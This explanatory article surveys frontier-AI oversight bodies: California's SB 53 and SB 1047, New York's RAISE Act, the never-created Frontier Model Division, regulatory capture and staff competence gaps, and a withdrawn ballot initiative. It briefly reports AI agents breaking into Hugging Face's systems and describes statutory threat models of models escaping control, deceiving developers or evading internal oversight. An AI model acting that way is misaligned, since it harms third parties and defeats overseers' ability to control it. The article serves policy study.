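# Government AI regulators and the risk of captured or under-qualified oversight bodies

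## What does a government AI oversight body do, and how can it fail?

A government AI oversight body is a public office that collects information from the companies developing the most capable AI models. Depending on its powers, it may also check that information, test the models, write rules for the companies or order them to stop. Such offices are new. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. In California the reports go to the state's emergency-management agency, and in New York they will go to a new office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. The US federal government, Britain and the European Union also have oversight bodies. Most of the debate is about whether the people in these offices can judge what the companies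 tell them, and whose interests they will serve.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Chatbots and coding assistants run on foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems.

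"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use training compute as a stand-in, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York uses the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

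The choice of training compute rests partly on its correlation with capability. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as a useful proxy for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) links it to danger as well, because larger training runs have brought higher capabilities, many of which, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. Compute is also convenient, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, whether the rule is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because companies mostly keep their figures secret.

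A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, which would be a heavy load for any small office. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays the company's clarification that this figure includes later rounds of training, so those models fall outside California's law even though it counts those rounds.

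Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the event, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), and McCandlish blamed the threshold for this gap. The incident was reportable in Europe, though future ones may not be, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen its law, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

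Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert group before SB 53. In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures, as well as the number it is set at.

### What developers have to report

The California and New York laws require four kinds of document, all based on the concept of catastrophic risk. Both statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes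 its developer's or user's control.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. In it they explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what precautions they then take, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need in order to copy the model). The state can judge a developer's conduct against its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can make it easy to follow by promising little.

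When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic information, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The state should be able to learn from this what the company found in the model and whether it followed its own plan, but it receives only summaries of the assessments, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details.

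Companies use models internally before releasing them, so oversight that begins at release comes late. Large developers therefore send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They normally do this every three months, but in California a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. One danger lawmakers had in mind is a model that gets around the company's own oversight mechanisms, which nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

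Finally, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days from discovering an incident. New York allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. If people are in imminent danger, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are meant to warn the state while there is time to act, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm when a catastrophic risk comes about, and a model's deception of its own developer where this materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may well fall outside this definition.

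### A ladder of powers

What an office can do with these documents varies a great deal. It helps to think of its powers as a ladder:

1. Receiving reports: California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which developers can file incident reports and confidential risk summaries.
2. Reviewing them: the same office must review the incident reports that developers file, and may review those that members of the public send in.
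3. Testing models: Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024.
4. Making rules: New York's new office may issue regulations, including demands for further information after an incident.
5. Ordering a halt: in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

The work gets harder for staff at each step up. Receiving reports requires only someone who can run a secure mailbox. Reviewing them requires someone who knows what a good report looks like, and testing requires engineers, computers and access to the model. An official who orders a halt must be confident enough in the evidence to defend the order in court against a company with better-paid experts. Neither the California nor the New York statute gives its office the power to order a halt; both rely on civil penalties.

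The California and New York legislatures hope for slightly different things from incident reporting. California's found that it would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerged. The matching passage in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says only "monitor effectively", which can be done by keeping records, whereas assessment takes more than that.

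Sources disagree about how much power California's SB 53 gives the government to verify AI companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach that trusts companies to manage their risks and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The wording of the statute supports ARI's objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the provisions on frameworks and risk summaries give it no power to inspect a company or test its models. The Carnegie report also argues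 that California should strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

An AI developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. For example, McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute figures, so until a leading company corrected them in December 2026, California officials had little way of knowing that the state's definition missed most of that company's new models.

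Mandatory reports give regulators more of the facts that companies have, but do less to help them understand those facts. Someone who reads that a model scored 20 percent on a test of dangerous skills still has to know how the company ran the test, what a more determined tester would have tried, and what the company chose not to measure. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila, points out that companies can select favourable evidence, or hand over so much complicated material that officials cannot work through it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that honestly reports a weak test may not have broken any rule.

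### Capture and the competence gap

An oversight body can fail through regulatory capture, when it consistently serves the interests of those it regulates, or of another special interest, at the public's expense. It can also fail through a competence gap, when its staff are unable to make all the judgments its legal duties require.

In a captured office, someone may see that a company's test is weak and accept it anyway, perhaps because the director hopes for a job at the company or a governor wants its next data centre built in the state. Pressure can also come from outside industry. A politician might press the office to punish a company that has fallen out of favour, and an advocacy group that pays the salaries of seconded staff might lead the office to treat every model as dangerous. In an under-qualified office, the staff want to protect the public, but they accept the weak test because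 they cannot tell it from a good one.

A captured office and an under-qualified one can look identical to an outsider, since both have approved a bad report. One clue is that a captured office errs in favour of whoever has captured it, while an honest but under-qualified office should err in both directions, approving weak reports and holding up sound ones over trifles. It matters which fault an office has because training staff to read test results won't make a compromised director independent, and conflict-of-interest rules won't make up for a lack of expertise.

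The competence gap also depends on the office's duties. An office that only files reports can do so with clerks and has no gap. A gap opens if the legislature then tells the office to judge the reports but gives it no new staff.

### How one failure leads to the other

Suppose a state sets up an office of four lawyers and administrators. A company sends it a report on a new model. Testers gave the model a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it completed 20 percent of them. The company's framework treats anything under 50 percent as safe, so the report concludes that the model is safe.

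An experienced tester would ask why the model had only one attempt. Getting a model to show its full ability, known as elicitation, usually means letting it try repeatedly and giving it useful tools. If a model has a one-in-five chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A criminal would also try more than once. But nobody in the office has ever run such a test, so one of the lawyers calls the company, and a helpful member of its safety team says that single attempts are standard practice.

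The next quarter the lawyer calls again, because the explanation was clear and nobody else was available to give one. Later the office asks the company to comment on a draft template for reports, and one attempt per task becomes part of the template. Then a more careful rival submits a report based on ten attempts per task, with a much higher score. The office opens an inquiry into the rival because the score is worrying and the report departs from the usual format.

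The office in this story now applies one company's standards to the whole industry, to that company's advantage, although nobody took a bribe or lied and its staff would sincerely deny any bias. Von Knebel calls this kind of dependence information capture, and argues that understaffed and underfunded regulators are especially prone to it because they rely on the companies for data, help and even personnel. The brief supports this with short case sketches from other industries rather than measurements, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how often it operates.

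### Remedies that pull against each other

An oversight body can gain expertise by hiring people who have trained or tested frontier models. Most of them learned to do it at one of the developers, and they bring friendships, habits of thought and sometimes hopes of returning. A state can guard against this with a cooling-off period, a rule that bars officials from joining the industry for some time after they leave. But von Knebel notes that such rules make the job less attractive to talented candidates, who must think about their next job. Protecting the office against capture therefore makes it somewhat less competent.

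The pool of qualified people is small enough that the notes to a single report, *Trust but Verify*, show contributors moving to both government and AI companies. Michael Chen, who worked on the report at Oxford, is now at California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it and co-led the earlier California report, has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, has gone to OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small circle, though they are not evidence of bias in anyone's work.

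Borrowing outside experts costs less than hiring them, but it can also expose an oversight body to industry influence. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, of whom four were ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight", as von Knebel recounts. Such a panel can teach officials a great deal about the technology, but it can also determine what they regard as reasonable. When the panel disbands, the office loses that expertise unless its own staff have learned from the panel.

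Secrecy creates a similar problem. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and restricts internal-use reports to officials who need to see them. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and companies will be more candid if their rivals cannot read what they file. But it also shuts out academics and journalists, who could have spotted the flaw that the four lawyers missed and are the most likely to notice an office treating a favoured company leniently.

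A legislature might try to avoid these problems by leaving officials as little as possible to decide. The 10^26 threshold, for example, takes no expertise to apply once the compute figure is known, and it leaves lobbyists nothing to argue about. But it went out of date within about a year of SB 53's passage. An office with the power to change the threshold could have responded faster, but it would have needed staff able to judge where to set it, and every developer would have had a reason to try to win them over. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year after hearing from academics, the open-source community, other government bodies and the industry, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

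## What was California's Frontier Model Division, and why was it never created?

The Frontier Model Division was a state office that would have received and reviewed reports from the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed it in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He removed it from the bill on 15 August 2024 after complaints about the office, including that it would have no experience building frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to which models it covered.

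### A division of the Department of Technology

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between then and September, and the proposed office changed several times.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill's 20 March version, which placed the division inside the California Department of Technology. The department's head is the state's chief information officer, who is responsible for planning the government's own computer systems and keeping their costs down. That work would do little to prepare someone to judge whether a model can help build a chemical weapon.

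The bill would have required some developers to follow the division's guidance. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. Developers who could not do so would have had to implement all "covered guidance", which included any guidance the division published. The division would also have run confidential meetings where companies could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and advised the Legislature on AI bills when asked.

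Under the exemption, companies would have sent the office sworn statements about models that did not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train the model before knowing.

### The Board of Frontier Models

The bill changed most in June, when it reached the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing the exemption and giving the division larger powers to reset the compute threshold and to accredit the auditors whose approval developers would need. The committee recognized that one office would then decide both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied.

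In response, the committee proposed moving the division to the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology, and putting a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge. The Governor would appoint one member from the AI industry, one from the open-source community (developers who release models for anyone to download and modify) and one from academia, all subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one more. The committee hoped this mix would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

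Such a board guards against capture by having members with rival interests watch each other. The one industry member out of five could not win a vote alone. But the June text did not bar members from owning shares in a company they oversaw, or from working for one, and the executive officer who ran the board served at the Governor's pleasure. As a further safeguard, the 3 July version, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), let employees of the division report the division's own violations of the law to the State Auditor.

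### What its staff would have needed to know

The June text required a range of skills that few offices have under one roof.

The first was reviewing annual certifications. A developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The certification had to describe the "critical harms" the model might cause, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from specified causes, or something comparably grave. It also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The division would review the certifications every year and publish a summary of its findings. Judging whether a company had tested its model thoroughly enough, rather than just checking that the right officer had signed, takes someone who has run capability evaluations, and often a chemist or a biologist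 as well.

Incident reports would have arrived within 72 hours of a developer learning of the event. The bill counted any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm through one of four routes:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, leak, misuse or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm.

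This definition covered incidents that hurt nobody, so it was broader than the ones California and New York later enacted. The division would have needed security engineers who could quickly sort serious reports from trivial ones. It would also have had to publish the reports in anonymized form, which is hard when only a handful of companies train models of this size. Finally, it would have needed people who understood emergency management, because it had to advise on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response.

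The division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Many of these would have depended on whether a developer had given "reasonable assurance" against an "unreasonable risk". The bill specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The division's staff would have had to turn disputes about test methods into evidence a court could use. Under the July text, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or roughly $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. The penalty for later violations could reach 30 percent.

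Accrediting auditors is hard because an office must first know what a good audit looks like. From 1 January 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. A slow or overcautious division could therefore have delayed every release in the state, while a lax one could have accredited auditors who passed every model. By 3 July, the bill no longer included the accreditation scheme. Developers would instead hire an auditor each year, and the division would publish guidance on how to conduct an audit.

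Setting fees would have required only ordinary budgeting skills, but the income was hard to predict. The division could have charged developers only enough to cover its reasonable costs. The committee estimated that the threshold was about ten times the computing power used for any model that then existed, so nobody knew how many companies would pay. The fees would have gone into a special fund, which the division could spend only when the Legislature appropriated the money. This would have kept developers from directly controlling the division's budget, although a hostile Legislature could have withheld the funds.

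The text set no minimum staff size or staff qualifications for the division. It listed the division's duties and left the state to find people who could perform them.

### How far it could move the threshold

Until 2027, the bill would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power for it cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 1 January 2027, the division would have reset the operations threshold every year.

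The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the training compute threshold to be adjustable in either direction. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. If models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless, the state should raise the threshold, "if for no other reason than to avoid overwhelming the Frontier Model Division".

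The committee described the division's discretion as "considerably constrained". Each update had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. The division had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, companies and the open-source community. If the division adopted no regulation by 2027, the original threshold stayed in force.

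Most of these limits were weak. Researchers disagree about how well computing power indicates danger, so an official could have found research to support quite different thresholds. Under the fallback, a captured or overwhelmed division could also have kept the old threshold by missing its deadline.

Only the Legislature could change the $100 million floor. The committee foresaw that if the cost of training a dangerous model fell below the floor, the division could not bring that model under the law, however well its staff understood the danger. The Claude models that fell below 10^26 operations in 2026 would probably have fallen below the $100 million floor too, so lowering the operations threshold would not have been enough to cover them.

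The June text gave the division more discretion over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become responsible for the result as if it had built a new model. Below that threshold, the original developer would stay responsible. The division would set the threshold from 2027, and the text included no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

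The committee doubted that the starting threshold was sensible. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A safe model might therefore become unsafe long before reaching the threshold. Choosing a better threshold would have required research, and a mistake could have imposed duties meant for the largest developers on small companies.

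### Anthropic's case against the division

The most detailed request to remove the office came from Anthropic, one of the companies it would have overseen. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the Legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments, including one to "eliminate the Frontier Model Division".

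Anthropic argued first that the state agencies would lack knowledge. Their "broad yet vague" mandate was to define standards in a fast-moving field with no established best practices, and "they also lack firsthand experience developing frontier models". As evidence, the company cited its own experience of spending months of its leaders' time drafting a safety policy, then finding many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. If the people who wrote a policy struggled to apply it, a new state office could easily prescribe the wrong thing.

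The letter also raised a worry about political capture. Anthropic wrote that many people reasonably feared the division would have "very wide latitude" and that its "opinions or political agenda" could lead it to harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies.

Anthropic proposed replacing prescribed standards with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but they would choose its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. The state would then have no standards to enforce in advance, so it would not need the Frontier Model Division.

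The point about inexperience was fair, since no state office had built a frontier model, but it is also an argument for hiring people who have. Anthropic's alternative would also have required expertise. After mass casualties, a judge or jury, who would know less about frontier models than a specialist office, would have had to decide whether a company's protocol had fallen short of best practice. The Government Operations Agency, which Anthropic wanted to put in charge of the compute threshold, would have had no more experience of building models than the division.

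Anthropic also wanted that agency to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The company has more recently called for a lower threshold, which suggests that in 2024 it was hard even for a leading developer to foresee which way the threshold would need to move. This is a reason to let an agency adjust it in either direction.

Trade associations objected to the bill as a whole. The objections that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June do not mention the division. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of associations, complained of "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements", heavy penalties, and liability for what other people did with a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the bill's rules would entrench the largest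 AI companies. Moving a few duties to another agency would not have addressed these objections.

### What the sponsors gave up and what they kept

The amendments of 15 August removed the division. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he explained that the change responded to people "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". He did not directly address Anthropic's charge of inexperience in the overview, but the sponsors enlarged the board from five members to nine and reserved seats for specialists.

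Calvin wrote that the Government Operations Agency had taken over the division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The enrolled bill, the final text that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, divided the work as follows.

| Task | June 2024 version | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving annual compliance statements | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
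| Receiving incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Updating the compute threshold | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Issuing safety guidance | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Overseeing auditors | Frontier Model Division, through accreditation | Government Operations Agency, through binding rules that the board approves |
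| Advising the Attorney General on violations | Frontier Model Division | No office named |
| Charging fees to cover costs | Frontier Model Division | No provision |

One opponent, the newsletter From the New World, called the change a trick, claiming that Wiener had merely renamed the division the Board of Frontier Models. This was wrong, because the bill had included both bodies since June. The writer had a point, since much of the state's power over developers survived, but the bill had lost the office whose main job was to read developers' submissions.

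Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General's lawyers would have received incident reports and compliance statements without the technical adviser that earlier versions had given them. California would have relied instead on expertise from private auditors and the federal government. The bill moved the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026, although the agency had until January 2027 to write the rules for them. It also required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

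The larger board had to include experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as well as two academics with expertise in AI. The bill now also required members to be "free of direct and indirect external influence" and barred them from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, which would probably have kept a covered developer's employees out of the industry seat. But members could still join a developer immediately after leaving the board, and whoever had appointed a member could dismiss that member at will, which could have undermined the ban on taking instructions.

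The changes mostly won Anthropic over. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) noted that some of the division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, and worried that the agency might use its influence over auditors to steer companies before any harm had occurred. The company thought stricter, more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

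### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then passed it 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and feared that this bill would hold back useful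 innovation.

None of these reasons concerned the regulator's competence. In the message, Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing what the bill would do, without criticizing the board. He wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but did not discuss whether state officials could do so, or the annual updates the bill required for that purpose.

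Those updates would not have resolved the main objection, because the $100 million floor would still have excluded small models. But a regulator would have had more to do under Newsom's preferred approach. Judging a system's "actual risks" requires testing it and understanding how people use it. Extending the law to smaller models would also have given the regulator many more developers to oversee and more reports to read.

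Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024) nonetheless treated the veto as the end of "unworkable restrictions" on AI development. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations.

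After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, Wiener's follow-up bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

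## What are the arguments for and against a dedicated division?

A dedicated division is a government office whose main job is to receive and review developer reports on frontier models. SB 1047 contained one version of the idea, but the arguments apply to any government that collects such reports. Supporters mostly cite expertise and timing. Opponents think the office would be easy to capture or too powerful, or that the federal government or the courts should do its work instead.

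### Why have specialists?

Judging a developer's tests takes practice. Someone who has read fifty reports on hacking ability is more likely to notice what the next one leaves out. Officials get that practice only by working on one subject for years, so supporters of a dedicated division conclude that the state needs an office with no other duties. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a ballot initiative, proposed a California AI Safety Commission that would develop its expertise while operating. At first it could have issued emergency orders only for a short list of grave harms, because of "the need for caution before the Commission has developed full expertise and procedures".

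But an office loses expertise when its staff leave, and the companies can usually pay them more. Experience also goes out of date quickly in this field. An official who learned to judge question-and-answer tests in 2023 would have had to relearn much of the job once models began working alone for hours. The argument is sound for a state that can hire and keep specialists.

A single recipient can also compare reports. If one developer gives its model one attempt at each hacking task and another gives ten, a person who reads both reports will ask why. Each year, Oldham's commission would have published the best practices that at least one company had shown to be feasible. Somebody must have all the reports to compare them, though that person could work in an existing agency. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states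 pass confidential reports to each other through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then receive the reports, but each state would still need someone who understood them.

Another argument for a dedicated division is that the staff now responsible may be unable to judge a safety test. Emergency managers train for fires and earthquakes, and prosecutors train to prove violations of law. In *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, Chris McKay asked whether the Office of Emergency Services would know what to do with a report of deceptive behaviour by a model, and whether the Attorney General's staff could evaluate a safety framework. But existing agencies could hire specialists, and the Office of Emergency Services has already recruited one of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*. Specialists may have less influence there,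 however, because the director is occupied with wildfires every summer.

Technical definitions also need regular updating, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues in its title. Legislatures are slow, so supporters would give the job to an agency. SB 53 leaves this consequential decision to elected legislators, who are accountable to voters, but its threshold went out of date before the first yearly recommendations for changing it were due. Oldham's commission would have had to update its threshold within 90 days of evidence that the threshold was missing dangerous models. The commission could also have subpoenaed companies' compute figures, a power that may matter more than the deadline.

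The last argument is that an agency can act before harm occurs, while courts mostly act afterward, and some harms are too large to repair. Newsom relied on this reasoning in November 2026, when he said that California "isn't waiting until it is too late". According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state had just gone to court over a harm that had already occurred. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, as reported in Newsweek's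 *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

Lawsuits do prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one, and a judge can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt. An agency with the power to act early can also make mistakes. If it halts a harmless model, the people who would have benefited may never know. Early action also depends on legal powers, which a legislature can give to any agency. The timing argument therefore supports giving someone the authority to intervene, but it supports a specialist office only because whoever has that authority must judge evidence quickly.

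### The California AI Safety Commission

Oldham's initiative (25-0034) shows what an office might look like if its author accepted all of these arguments. The Governor would have appointed three of the commission's seven members, the Attorney General two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly one each. Members would have served staggered six-year terms, and nobody could have dismissed them without cause, a protection the board in SB 1047 lacked.

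Every member needed demonstrated expertise, but expertise in corporate governance, technology regulation or the economics of technological change was enough. Seven lawyers and economists who had never tested a model could have met the requirement. The technical knowledge would have had to come from the staff, whom the commission could pay more than normal state salaries, and from outside evaluators it certified.

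The strict conflict-of-interest rules excluded anyone who had received more than $100,000 from frontier companies in any of the previous three years, which would have covered almost every researcher at a leading developer. For five years after leaving, a member could not work for a frontier company or accept more than $10,000 a year from one. An engineer who left a developer to serve one full six-year term would have had to stay out of frontier companies for about 14 years, including three before the term and five after it. These rules would have made it hard to influence a commissioner with the promise of a job, but they would also have kept out most people with recent knowledge of how developers test their models. The text also disqualified anyone with more than $250,000 in a single frontier company and allowed holdings under $50,000 with recusal, but it had no rule for holdings in between.

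Companies would have written plans for preventing five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, damage to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would have certified companies whose plans matched the industry's best practices. A certified company could have expanded its models' capabilities on 14 days' notice, while an uncertified one would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed the expansion for up to 180 days.

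If the commission missed its deadline, the law would have treated the expansion as approved. The company would also have had 15 days to answer any draft assessment of harm, which would have left the staff at most 30 days to write one. An understaffed commission would have approved models by falling behind, and the companies would have had little reason to want it better staffed.

The commission could have delayed a company only by pointing to a certified rival that did better, so it could never have delayed the whole industry. If every company neglected the same danger, none would have faced a delay for it, short of an emergency order. The commission would also have had to find that a delay was necessary to stop a company "advancing ahead of Certified competitors". FREOPP, a think tank, calls complex AI regulation "a subsidy to incumbents" because large companies can afford more lawyers.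 Under this initiative, incumbents would have had the further advantage of setting the terms, because the certified leaders' own practices would have become the standard for their competitors.

The companies would have funded the commission through registration fees of up to $5 million each and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue, capped at $20 million. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by these payments and by penalties. This would have spared taxpayers most of the expense, but two companies paying the maximum could have supplied an entire $40 million budget, and losing either would have halved it. The office also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California in response to the rules.

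Voters never decided on the proposal because Oldham withdrew it three weeks after the state cleared it for circulation. Oldham needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Hackeling (2026) notified county officials of the withdrawal on 26 February in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*.

Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, which polices campaigns in California, to investigate Oldham's connections. His stepsister held a senior job at Anthropic, and his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. Oldham called the Anthropic connection a coincidence, and said he had written the text himself with help from chatbots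 and never meant it as a serious campaign. Anthropic denied any involvement and opposed the initiative. The episode is weak evidence about whether an independent commission would work, but it shows how quickly a dispute over a regulator's design can shift to which company is behind the proposal.

### Objections to the office itself

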